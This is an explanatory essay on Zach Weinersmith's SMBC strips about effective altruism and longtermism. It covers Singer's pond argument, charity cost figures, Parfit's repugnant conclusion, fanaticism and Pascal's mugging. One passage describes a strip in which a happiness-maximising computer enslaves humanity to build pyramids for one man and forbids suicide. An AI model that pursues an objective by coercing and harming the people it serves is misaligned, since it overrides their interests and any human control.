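# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on effective altruism and longtermism

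## The comic, its author and the ideas it jokes about

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a webcomic by the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. Several of its strips joke about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find which ways of helping others do the most good, and about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The jokes target the underlying ideas that people should do as much good as they can, that charities can be ranked numerically, that welfare adds up across enormous populations, and that people alive now should act for the sake of people thousands of years in the future.

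Weinersmith, born in 1982, launched Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal (SMBC) in January 2002, while he was a college student, as a three-panel strip about college students. He switched to single-panel gags later that year, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach*. He now draws both short and long strips, most of them unconnected, and posts almost daily. He posted *Future*, tagged "ai", on 21 October 2026. Robots, aliens and God appear constantly, as do thought experiments that take a whimsical notion, in SF Encyclopedia's phrase, "to extremes and beyond". Moral philosophers do much the same thing seriously when they take a principle that sounds harmless and push it until it fails, which is probably why so many of these strips are easy to restate as arguments.

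An SMBC strip usually has two extras besides the drawn panels. Hovering over the image shows a line called the title text, and a red button underneath opens a bonus panel, which fans call the votey. Lakdawalla (2012), in *SMBC on NASA announcements*, told newcomers to look for the "second punch line" there. In *How AI Reporting Works*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2021) reposted a strip he thought "somewhat unfair, but still funny", presenting the punchline, title text and bonus panel one by one before showing the whole strip. This is a sensible way to read SMBC because the extras often change the joke. Older strips need more care because their extras may not be original. SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* dates the bonus panel in its present form to November 2006 and the title text, less certainly, to the mid-2010s, and Weinersmith has since added bonus panels to strips that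 lacked them.

Quoting a strip accurately can be difficult because the official site publishes the panels as images, with only the date, tags and title text in machine-readable form. The most convenient source for the dialogue is the fan-run SMBC Wiki. Volunteers have transcribed some strips panel by panel, naming the speaker of each line. A bot transcribed the others using Amazon's text-recognition software, and according to the wiki's *Main Page*, the results have "a lot of errors".

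The bot's transcripts misread some words, but a bigger problem is that they don't show who is speaking or where each panel begins and ends. In the transcript of one strip about superhuman AI, the doubts and the boasts run together, though it is easy to work out from the sense which character is boasting. In a strip where one character defends a moral theory and another ridicules it, attributing a line to the wrong character can reverse the joke. Machine transcripts are therefore good enough for getting the gist of a strip but less reliable for its exact wording.

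SMBC Wiki's *Longtermism* page includes a hand-made transcript of the strip. The wiki's editors think the bonus panel, in which God looks down from the clouds, is there by mistake, because the same panel appears under the next day's strip and fits that one better. The panel is therefore not a reliable basis for interpreting the longtermism joke.

### The ideas

A critical essay in The New Atlantis introduced effective altruism as the philosophy that charity should serve its recipients rather than its donors, that doing more good is better than doing less, and that there should be some way to measure the difference. The essay conceded that this sounds "entirely innocuous". These ideas do sound innocuous, and most of the disputes start when people try to do the measuring.

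The standard tool for measuring under uncertainty is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives, or for a research project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives. The project's is

0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives.

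A donor who maximises expected value picks the project, even though it has a 99 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The same reasoning applies to much smaller chances. If the chance of success were a million times smaller and the prize a million times larger, the expected value would still be 20. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow this reasoning however small the chance becomes.

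The strips usually measure expected value in welfare. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. Adding one happy person to the world while leaving everyone else exactly as they were increases that sum, so a total utilitarian has to say the world got better. Someone who thinks morality is about making people happy, and doesn't particularly care about creating additional happy people, will disagree.

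Much of the case for longtermism rests on two claims, that the future could hold vastly more people than the present and that their welfare counts as much as anyone's. If both are true, a small change in how the future goes can outweigh a large benefit today. Longtermism treats the far future as one key moral priority among others, while strong longtermism makes it the top priority. In practice, longtermists give much of their attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value.

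A person can hold one of these ideas without the others, though people often treat them as a package. A joke about one may therefore not apply to another at all. Human extinction would kill everyone alive now, which is a good reason to prevent it even for someone who has never thought about the far future. A person can also care about the far future without being a total utilitarian. They might want later generations to have good lives but not mind how many people there are. In *Long-termism vs. existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter listed longtermism and existential risk as separate "memes" that the movement might put before the public to see which would catch on.

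### Weinersmith in his own voice

The title text is often in the first person, but it isn't a reliable guide to Weinersmith's opinions, because nothing in the format separates sincere remarks from jokes. In autumn 2026, he wrote under Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal's *Hun* (2026) that he believed the comic was "making fun of naive objections to consequentialism", but that he was "not 100% certain". (Consequentialism is the family of theories, including total utilitarianism, on which only outcomes make an act right or wrong.) Under *Paradox* (2026), from the same autumn, he assured readers that he had been "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us". The first remark might be half sincere, but the second plainly isn't.

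Interviews are a better guide, mainly a conversation of about three hours with Luisa Rodriguez in May 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit from the effective altruism movement. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen described the nonprofit's mission as working out how people can do the most good with their careers, and then telling them. Weinersmith came on the podcast to discuss *A City on Mars* (2023), which he wrote with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. The couple set out to write an enthusiastic book about settling space, but they changed their minds about two years into the research and started calling themselves "space bastards".

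Rodriguez began with the argument that a space colony would save humanity from a near-term catastrophe. Weinersmith asked what share of funds would go to space settlement if you could allocate them however you liked to get humanity through the next century, and answered, "I would say it's probably zero."

Weinersmith's reasons were practical. A Mars settlement that could outlive the Earth would need something like a million people, possibly several orders of magnitude more. It would also need goods like advanced microchips, which take a globalised economy of billions of people to make and are so light that importing them would always be cheaper. His one serious data point on feeding settlers was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived on 3.14 acres for two years in the early 1990s and lost a good deal of weight. Scaled up linearly, a million people would need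 roughly 390,000 acres of greenhouse, which Weinersmith put at double the size of Singapore. If the catastrophe is climate change, a badly overheated Earth would still be far more liveable than Mars. He said anyone who just wants a pocket of survivors should "dig a hole or put a city underwater".

The answer "probably zero" was about one item in the budget, though out of context it could read as a dismissal of existential risk. Weinersmith took for granted that surviving the century is worth spending money on and asked where the money would help most, which is how an effective altruist would also frame the question.

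He also thought that settling space could make things worse. An object moving at three kilometres per second hits with the energy of its own weight in TNT. Objects in low orbit move more than twice as fast, and since energy grows with the square of speed, each tonne carries the energy of more than four tonnes of TNT. He argued that existential risk is higher in a world where many countries, companies and rich individuals have millions of tonnes of hardware overhead. He made a similar point about asteroids, borrowing from Carl Sagan, Steven Ostro and the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Dinosaur-killing asteroids arrive perhaps once in 50 to 100 million years, so it isn't obvious that giving humans the power to steer them lowers the danger. Both risks are unlikely but very bad, and he was content to leave open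 which is greater.

Weinersmith was more open to arguments about the very long run. He rated one argument for settlement, which he called "the cathedral of survival", "superficially plausible". It holds that humanity should eventually have a second home in case of disaster on Earth, and that since the project will take generations, people might as well start now, though they will die before it is finished. Rodriguez asked whether the point was to protect humanity or to have more of it, adding that she felt great about more people living good lives. He said that he and his wife had mostly stuck to survival, which seemed more important "than the philosophical stuff". He found the thought that humanity could have either the Earth or the rest of the universe "quite compelling", but asked whether settling space soon would make getting the rest of the universe more likely or less. His disagreement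 was about when to settle space, and a longtermist could share all of these views.

AI came up several times, usually because Rodriguez raised it. One question was whether AI systems that do science could shorten the schedule. Weinersmith was "excited about this AI stuff" and said that, after the last few years, he had no idea what even the next five would look like. But the lowest estimate he had found for a self-sufficient colony was 100,000 people, and it came from an optimist, Casey Handmer, who assumed big advances in robotics. Weinersmith argued that if Mars becomes feasible once every person has the equivalent of 100 robot butlers, going there is "the aesthetic choice of an advanced humanity" and hardly urgent. He said anyone tempted by such a future should first "make sure humanity makes it through the next century".

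That last remark is as close as he came to the effective altruist argument for putting existential risk first, and he didn't tie it to any particular risk. He mentioned AI as a threat to humanity's survival only in a joke near the end, about robots doing all the chores "until they kill us". He was torn on AI regulation. He wondered whether lawmakers would wait until a robot had started killing people, just as the superpowers had agreed on space law only after scaring themselves with nuclear tests in space. But he also warned against making rules before anyone knows what needs regulating. He found it "a little creepy" to watch AI encroach on his own career, and hoped it might at least leave him more time for his roses.

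Weinersmith directly mentioned effective altruists only in passing, saying they were "up on" the case against eating beef as he explained why nobody should take cows to Mars. His own moral reasoning in the interview partly matched theirs. He said that if asteroid mining could end world poverty, he would at least see room for debate about the risks. He also considered consent. An adult who knows the dangers may sign a waiver and go, he argued, but having children on Mars to find out whether it works would be a pointless experiment on someone who had no say.

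The Foresight Institute (2025), a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, released another interview with him, *Zach Weinersmith*, the following January. Its listed highlights are all about space: law, radiation, Biosphere 2, and whether humans can reproduce in low gravity.

The exchange in the 2024 conversation most relevant to the strips about huge populations began when Rodriguez asked about sending digital minds into space, conscious software that would need no air, food or gravity. Weinersmith said he hadn't thought about it much, but it seemed a way to go if the goal was simply to have minds around other stars, since he doubted that humans "made of meat" would ever get there. He added that he didn't know effective altruism's stance on filling the universe with nonhuman minds. "Are more minds better? I don't know." Rodriguez called it "a pretty big open question" and suggested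 that more happy minds might be better. For a total utilitarian the question is hardly open, because adding minds is better, however many there already are, if their lives are worth living and nobody else loses by it.

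## Charity, sacrifice and doing the most good

Effective altruists owe much of their case for giving to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, and in particular to his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer wrote it while millions of refugees from East Bengal were going without food, shelter and medicine. The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
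2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and most of what they would give up, such as new clothes, has no comparable importance.

It follows that they ought to give, and that failing to give is wrong rather than merely ungenerous.

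Most of the controversy is about the second premise, which Singer defended with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the walker should wade in and save the child, even though it means muddy clothes. Singer then argued that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. He also offered a weaker premise, which doesn't require people to sacrifice anything morally significant, but he preferred the strong one.

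The rescuer's clothes became more expensive in later versions of the story. In a 2009 version in Australian Book Review, the rescuer ruins new shoes and gets a suit wet and muddy.

### The price of the coat

In the strip that SMBC Wiki numbers 7290, a man in a suit sees a child neck-deep in a lake and declares, "Saving a life is more important than my clothing!" The child, who is also a utilitarian, objects that the coat is worth several hundred dollars and that, because incomes are so unequal, selling it could save the poorest children in other countries. While they stop to think, a trolley runs them both over, and the driver calls out, "It's okay! I saved three people!" According to the title text, the driver then drowns, "so it's a moral stalemate", with three people dead and three saved. In the bonus panel, the driver proposes donating the victims' organs.

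The child's objection fairly applies Singer's second premise, under which the man has to wade in only if he sacrifices nothing of comparable moral importance. If the coat is really worth two or three lives, he would be sacrificing something comparable.

It isn't worth that much. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimated a cost of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for its four top charities, according to the 2025 forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* Suppose the coat sells for $500. Then it buys between

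500 ÷ 5,500 ≈ 0.09 and 500 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 0.14 of a life,

while wading in saves a whole one. The man should ignore the child and get wet.

A worked example from 2024, GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, helps explain what it means to buy a fraction of a life. Preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria costs $1.37 per child per monthly cycle, and the average child gets 4.4 cycles, so a season costs about $6 per child. The price of the coat would therefore cover roughly 83 children, most of whom would have survived without the medicine. GiveWell estimated that preventing one death costs about $3,000, so the price of the coat would cover a sixth of that.

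Dividing total spending by total lives saved gives a rough check. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* states that the organisation directed $427 million to programmes it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or nearly $5,000 each. That somewhat overstates the cost, because GiveWell counted lives only for grants mainly meant to reduce deaths. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that more than $1 billion had saved over 100,000 lives. That is closer to $10,000 each, probably because some of the money went to raising incomes. At that rate, the price of the coat is a twentieth of the cost of saving a life.

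The child's objection succeeds if saving a life costs less than the coat would sell for, which means less than $500 here, or less than $250 if the sale has to save two children. Some charities come close to those figures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, jamie in chile cited an estimate of $675 per life that DMI, a charity running child-survival campaigns, had made of its own work. At that price, selling a $500 coat would still do less good than the rescue, but selling a $700 coat, which also counts as "several hundred dollars", would do slightly more.

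The child's argument assumes that the man will sell the coat and donate the money. If there is only a one in ten chance that he will, the break-even price for a $500 coat drops to $50 per life. If he wants to keep wearing the coat, staying dry saves nobody, and the argument fails however little it costs to save a life.

In a 2009 video, Singer said that the cost of a pair of shoes could "perhaps" save a life. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, disputed this in a LessWrong post, *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* (2013). Sinick guessed that the average American owns no shoes costing more than $200, while GiveWell's estimate for its top charity was then just under $2,300 per life, and the true cost was probably higher because the most impressive estimates tend to be the most inflated. At $200 a life, the price of a $500 coat would save more than two children,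 and the child in the lake would be right. Singer's argument for giving and the child's argument against being rescued both get stronger as saving lives abroad gets cheaper.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of GiveWell's directors, replied that Sinick wanted more precision than anyone could have. He argued that the gap in wealth between rich and poor countries is enough to show people can help others a lot by giving up a little. That seems right as a reason to give, but it wouldn't settle the argument at the lake, because the answer there depends on the price.

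### What the dilemma leaves out

Before the trolley arrives, the man and the child wonder whether invented dilemmas like theirs leave out the ties between neighbours, "market structures" and the limits of development economics. Their discussion ends there, but effective altruists have answers to all three doubts.

Local bonds matter because people who save each other's children from drowning can trust one another. It would be frightening to live in a town where passers-by checked the resale value of their coats before helping a drowning child. Another strip on SMBC Wiki makes a similar point. If a surgeon would kill whenever a utilitarian calculation favored it, everyone would be terrified of going near surgeons. A utilitarian can accept this and count the lost trust as a harm, which strengthens the case for saving the drowning child.

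The worry about bonds is harder to answer when it concerns giving to strangers abroad instead of neighbours. A blogger with $5,000 to give away argued in *Effective Altruism* that it isn't realistic to worry about everyone giving this way, and that it would be good if many people did, but not everyone. This is a sensible answer for a small movement, but it also seems to imply that something would be lost if everyone gave this way.

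"Market structures" is the vaguest of the three. It may mean that donations change how other people spend their money. If a donor pays for malaria medicine, a government may spend less on it, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government buys instead. GiveWell adjusts for this in its $3,000 figure. In 2025 the problem was closer to the opposite, because governments cut foreign aid. GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs that the cuts created.

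No such adjustment addresses the complaint that charity leaves the causes of poverty alone. A commenter on Sinick's post imagined passing the pond every day and finding another child in it each time. At some point, the commenter said, you stop ruining your clothes and ask where the parents are and why nobody has put up a fence. Another commenter answered that with malaria there is no obvious person to tell. A third argued that bed nets are part of the fence, since they kill mosquitoes and interrupt transmission as well as protecting the sleeper.

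GiveWell (2017, updated April 2025) says that its cost-effectiveness estimates have many limitations, so it also gives significant weight to a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence. Some doubts are fairly easy to check, such as the common one that people use bed nets for fishing. In *How Much Money Saves A Life?*, Ozy replied that the Against Malaria Foundation checks whether people hang the nets over their beds, that 75 to 90 per cent of recipients use them, and that GiveWell's analysis already allows for the rest.

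Karnofsky fell back on measuring cash received instead of lives saved. GiveDirectly estimated at the time that about $900 of every $1,000 donated to it reached people living on roughly 65 cents a day. A family of four at that level consumes about $950 a year, so the $900 nearly doubles that. The price of the coat would cover almost half a year of a family's consumption, which is a lot of good but doesn't justify letting a child drown.

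### Superman

A donor who has saved one child can usually save another. Under Singer's strong premise, people must keep giving until another dollar would reduce their own welfare about as much as it would raise the recipient's, which would leave most people in rich countries much poorer. According to the demandingness objection, morality can't require that much, so a theory that implies it does must be mistaken.

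In an SMBC strip from July 2011, Superman gives up fighting criminals one at a time because he can do far more good by turning a crank to generate electricity. The work makes him miserable, but it brings humanity peace and plenty. Once the world no longer needs him, he has trouble finding work and ends up at a museum. In the MetaFilter discussion *That's WHY He's Superman*, one reader defended the traditional hero by saying he is not "Utilitarian Maximizer Man", adding, "Otherwise you'd just end up with that SMBC strip."

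A commenter under Sinick's post cited the strip as a reason to refuse Singer's conclusion. He also mentioned George Price, a population geneticist who gave away his possessions to homeless people and later killed himself. The commenter said that people run a generator until it wears out and then scrap it, and that any reasoning that leads to treating a person that way is broken, even if he couldn't say where. This is a legitimate way to argue, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. But it will only persuade people who are more confident that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true, and another commenter wasn't. He thought that Superman himself might choose the crank, since it would leave billions of people at peace and only one man miserable.

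Someone else asked why the man who saved the planet needed a job at all, since he could retire happily if one person in a few thousand volunteered to give him 0.1 per cent of their income. In a world of seven billion, one person in 5,000 would make 1.4 million donors, together giving him 1,400 average incomes.

This addresses Superman's retirement but not his years at the crank, which nobody else is strong enough to turn. Ordinary donors are in a better position because other people can give too. According to GiveWell, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. At $5,000 per death prevented, preventing four million deaths would cost $20 billion, or $20 each from a billion people. The actual cost would be higher, since the cheapest opportunities would run out and money can't prevent every death, but sharing it would hardly take over anyone's life.

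Singer had already considered this in 1972. If everyone gave a little, nobody would need to give a lot, but not everyone does, and a person deciding what to give has to start from what others will actually do. The possibility of sharing the burden is a good reason to persuade others to give, but it doesn't reduce what someone must give under Singer's premise if their neighbours refuse.

In practice, effective altruists tend to set a limit in advance. In *Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript 2020*, Harris describes the Giving What We Can pledge, in which people promise at least 10 per cent of their pre-tax income to the most effective charities. One reader of Sinick's post gave similar advice to a commenter who had said it would be easier to give nothing than to save ten lives and then decide that the eleventh cost too much. The reader thought constant moral pressure was unlikely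 to make anyone effective. That is a reason to have a limit, but it's hard to see how the strong premise would set it at a tenth.

### Felix

Superman gives up his life for everyone else. In strip no. 2569, from 2012, everyone else gives up theirs for a man called Felix.

The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, anyone trying to maximise total pleasure should give the monster every apple, even if everyone else starves. Utilitarians normally avoid this sort of result because people get less pleasure from each additional apple, so sharing them produces more pleasure overall, but the monster's pleasure doesn't diminish in this way.

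Weinersmith puts a computer in charge of the distribution and has it maximise total happiness, which it calculates as average happiness times the number of people. The happiness of Felix (Latin for "happy") compounds as he gets more, so humanity ends up in chain gangs building him pyramids, and nobody is allowed to commit suicide. Nozick's monster was a hypothetical objection to utilitarianism, but in the strip the computer has found such a monster and is acting on the theory.

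On LessWrong, commenters argued about whether the machine was doing its job properly. One thought that a machine maximising total happiness would clone Felix, while a machine maximising average happiness would kill everybody else. If Felix has 1,000 units of happiness and nine labourers have one each, the total is 1,009 and the average is about 101. Killing the labourers lowers the total to 1,000 but raises the average to 1,000. The two measures can rank outcomes differently only when the machine can add or remove people, because with a fixed population the total is a multiple of the average.

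Another commenter objected that cloning Felix would be a mistake if happiness compounds. If his happiness is the square of the number of pyramids he has, 100 pyramids give him 10,000 units, while two Felixes with 50 pyramids each would get 2,500 apiece, half as much in total. The same reasoning supports the ban on suicide, even if the labourers' lives are worse than nothing, provided their work adds more to Felix's happiness than their misery subtracts from the total.

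Some commenters rejected the setup. They argued that happiness might have a ceiling, in which case Felix would eventually stop being a good use of resources, or that the machine could stimulate his pleasure centres directly instead of having people build pyramids. A ceiling does block the strip's version, where the gains never end, but if it were high enough, everyone else would still have to work on the pyramids for a very long time.

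Effective altruists rely on a milder form of the same addition. A critic's essay, which MetaFilter users discussed under the title *I still wanted to help*, gives a simplified account of how the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, extended Singer's argument. If a $50 donation buys 50 pills and each pill adds a year to someone's life, the donor has added 50 years, which is like saving one drowning child. The sum is the same whether the years go to fifty people or to one. Felix gets every pyramid for the same reason, because only the total counts and not who receives what. With real charities, though, the poorest people usually gain most from an extra dollar, so this reasoning favors giving the price of a coat to a family living on 65 cents a day.

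Several of Weinersmith's strips satirise the goal of maximising happiness. In a strip on SMBC Wiki, a happy face appears in the sky and asks whether it may optimise humanity for happiness, and people immediately agree. In the title text, Weinersmith says he is "ever more in favor of this as a longterm policy for the universe". In another strip, humans tell an alien that the best ethics is trying to make everyone as happy as possible, and the alien responds sarcastically. Shmi, in *SMBC on human and alien values*, thought Weinersmith had "nailed it", but other LessWrong users disagreed about what the strip was criticising. One thought the joke refuted only utilitarianism that values nothing but happiness, another thought it was aimed at the belief in objective moral truths, and a third complained that anything looks silly "when you get idiots to represent it".

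SMBC Wiki's *Trolley* describes a strip in which a trolley is about to kill 500 people, and the only way to save them is to let it destroy the reproductive organs of a man who would otherwise have fathered 501 children. By a simple count of lives, the 500 should die. Most people would save them, which suggests that they give less weight to an unconceived child than to a person on the tracks.

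## Very large populations and tiny probabilities

Most readers can make up their minds about the trolley strip quickly. Adding up welfare gives stranger verdicts when one of the populations is enormous. Suppose a thousand people have blissful lives, worth 1,000 units of welfare each, while in another possible world a trillion people have lives barely worth living, worth one unit each. The totals are

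1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 and 10^12 × 1 = 10^12.

A total utilitarian has to say that the second world is a million times better. Making the thousand people happier only postpones the problem, because they would need more than a billion units each for their world to be better, and an even larger population could then exceed their total.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. As the EA Forum's *Repugnant conclusion* quotes him, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, "if other things are equal". Parfit wasn't recommending this and spent years looking for a theory that would avoid it.

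### A thousand Einsteins

Weinersmith took up the repugnant conclusion in the strip that SMBC Wiki numbers 7150, which probably dates from July 2024 if he kept to one strip a day. A philosopher explains the idea using a trillion slightly happy people and a thousand "blissed out" ones, and another character calls it dumb. That character argues that a society of a trillion would be a galaxy-spanning marvel. If one person in a billion is an Einstein, it would have a thousand of them, and if they haven't learned to manipulate brains yet, they will "about four seconds after they realize they want to". The thousand blissful people would have no complex division of labour, so they would have no modern medicine or reliable food supply, and sooner or later tragedy would reach them. The philosopher complains that mixing economics into philosophy "makes me feel gross", and the other character replies,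 "Grow up". The strip's title text recommends David Edmonds's "newish" biography of Parfit.

The character's arithmetic is correct. At the same rate, a society of a thousand would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing an Einstein. But by the end of the argument the trillion are in bliss and the thousand are suffering, so even someone who cared only about average happiness, not the total, would prefer the trillion. The character has made a good case for large populations but hasn't defended the repugnant conclusion.

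Parfit would reply that he fixed the welfare levels. Each of the trillion people gets one unit over a whole life, including the benefits of anything the Einsteins among them invent. If the inventions lift people to 1,000 units, these are no longer the people he was asking about. The character says that a repugnant world created in a simulation would "immediately cease its repugnance". That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what happens later, which Parfit's numbers already take into account. A character in another strip on SMBC Wiki treats the trolley problem the same way. He reasons that if beings have popped into existence just to face a moral dilemma, the obvious move is to kill as many people as possible and thwart the evil creator.

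The strip's choice of a thousand people also makes its argument easier. Parfit started with ten billion, which is more than the Earth has now and enough to sustain hospitals and supply chains. At 1,000 units each, they total ten trillion units, so a society with one unit per person would need more than ten trillion people to exceed that total. The larger society would still have far more Einsteins, about 10,000 against ten, but the smaller one would no longer collapse for lack of doctors.

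The economic argument matters in real decisions about population, where other things are never equal. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, gave two separate reasons for thinking it can be good to have children. Children grow up to innovate and do other useful things, and they also have happy lives of their own. The strip uses only the first reason. Weinersmith's podcast question about whether more minds are better concerns the second, so the usefulness of a thousand Einsteins doesn't help to answer it.

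### The existifier

The repugnant conclusion requires that the extra lives be worth living. An inventor drops that requirement in a strip from 22 May 2018, which SMBC Wiki transcribes in *Existence*. Someone has defended factory farming by arguing that there would be millions fewer chickens without it, so its opponents are wishing chickens out of existence. The inventor agrees and says he built the existifier because existence is "objectively good".

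The existifier creates fully conscious minds with false memories of a life. They soon realise that they are artificial brains trapped in a malicious creator's device. They feel searing pain, a voice reminds them that their families never existed, and they spend 100,000 years in solitary confinement before the machine flushes them away. Parallel processing completes all this in seconds, so by the inventor's reasoning, each existifier he builds makes him more ethical. He doesn't make the simulations nicer because he doesn't want people to think he's a "goody-goody".

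The inventor obviously isn't a benefactor, but he would be if existing were good whatever a life contains, because a tortured mind would then be better than no mind. So existing can't always be good, and the argument about the chickens fails, at least as the character states it.

The objection doesn't work against total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, including negative welfare. If each tortured life comes to −1,000 units, a million of them make the world a billion units worse. A total utilitarian would also suggest nicer simulations to the inventor. With the chickens, a total utilitarian would first ask whether their lives are above zero, which depends partly on what welfare is. MacAskill found it unclear whether wild animals have good lives if only conscious experience counts, but he was more optimistic if satisfying preferences counts, because most creatures want to go on living.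 A factory farmer might make the same argument, though a caged hen presumably has preferences besides staying alive.

A machine that also created 1,001 minds at +1 for every tortured mind at −1,000 would cause total utilitarians more trouble. Each batch would add one unit to the total, so in their view building the machine would be better than building nothing, even though the torture would continue.

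Ranking worlds by average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion, since the thousand average 1,000 units and the trillion average one. But it can favor creating tortured minds. If everyone alive is at −1,000, adding minds at −500 raises the average, so by this measure a slightly gentler existifier would be an improvement. MacAskill said that every view in population ethics has very unintuitive implications, that there is a formal proof of this, and that he finds the repugnant conclusion the "least bad" implication to accept. In Weinersmith's caption to the trolley strip on SMBC Wiki, the speaker says that studying population ethics has "completely obliterated" their belief in consistent moral frameworks.

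The title text of "Existence" adds that with a quantum computer "we can be infinitely ethical in finite time". The joke targets unbounded value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that total utilitarianism puts no upper limit on the value of creating good lives, so a machine that made happy minds would do more good the longer it ran. At any moment, such a machine would have made only finitely many minds, and so only finite value, whereas the imaginary quantum computer makes infinitely many minds in finite time. The joke involves no uncertainty, though, because the existifier always works.

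The EA Forum user philp wrote a satirical post after watching a video about digital minds surviving the heat death of the universe by thinking ever more slowly and hibernating. In it, philp argues that if the future could be infinite, anything with a nonzero chance of slightly reducing existential risk has infinite expected value. The examples are a £4 oat latte, an upgrade to business class and a second monitor, though philp says a third would be selfish.

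### Murder in small doses

Weinersmith made his own joke about small probabilities in a strip of 24 March 2025, transcribed on SMBC Wiki as *Evm*. EVM stands for "expected value of murder". If you pick two people at random and flip a coin for each to decide whether to stab them, the expected number of murders is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for stabbing one person outright. A character then spreads the risk over 10,000 people, and then over a million, keeping the EVM at 1. Coughing while ill or overusing antibiotics is loosely similar, but nobody calls it murder. So at some point total evil becomes totally fine, although the expected value never changes. The character concludes that ethics comes in discrete quanta, and that anything below "planck-badness" doesn't count.

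In the title text, Weinersmith asks readers not to "kick the math too hard", but one of the comic's estimates is far too high. A character supposes that an ordinary person's EVM is probably at least 1 a year. If that were true of everyone, about eight billion people would die every year. Around 60 million people actually die each year from all causes, which is less than one death per hundred people.

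The main puzzle survives the kicking. If the draws are independent, the chances work out as follows:

| People at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | about 63% |

However thinly the killer spreads the risk, somebody still probably dies. A rule that ignored every one-in-a-million chance separately would let him off completely.

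Planck-badness is close to a real proposal. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend versions of the idea. Beckstead and Thomas think the usual version is hopeless. Sometimes, as the table illustrates, every outcome has a probability below the threshold, and a theory can't ignore all of them. The answer also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may be likely, while each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely. They offer a repaired version that ignores only the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

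Any such threshold must also be low enough to allow ordinary caution. People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes, and they aren't considered fanatics for doing so.

### The mugger

Fanaticism concerns gambles in which almost certainly nothing happens, whereas in the EVM strip small chances add up until something probably happens. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain.

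Expected value implies this whenever value has no ceiling, because any V greater than v ÷ ε will do. Take a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a much larger number. The gamble wins if the number is above

1,000 ÷ 10^-12 = 10^15 lives.

A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 2 × 10^15 lives has an expected value of 2,000 lives. Someone who takes that chance instead of saving 1,000 people will, in all but one case in a trillion, let those people die and save no one.

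The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* credits the name to a blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which presents the problem as a robbery. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, he threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate the people and then kill them. Pascal's original wager, about belief in God, relied on an infinite reward. The mugger's threat is finite, so refusing to reason about infinity doesn't avoid the problem.

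At about $5,000 per life saved, five dollars given to a good charity saves 0.001 of a life. If the victim thinks there is a 10^-20 chance that the threat is real, paying has the higher expected value once the mugger threatens more than 10^17 people, and he can name any number he likes. Treating bigger threats as less believable helps the victim only if the probability falls faster than the number of people grows. If the probability is one divided by the number of people, the expected loss stays at one life, which is still far more than the five dollars would save at the charity. It is hard to justify a probability smaller than that when the mugger can name an unimaginably large number in a few words.

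Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to answer the mugger within ordinary decision theory. They adapt an old objection to Pascal's wager, that many gods are possible and they might reward opposite things. Many muggers are possible too, and this one stands out only because he is the one talking. Keeping the five dollars might also, by some equally remote chance, bring about something enormous. That seems a good reason to refuse him as long as the remote possibilities on the two sides roughly cancel, but it gets weaker when there is real evidence for one of them.

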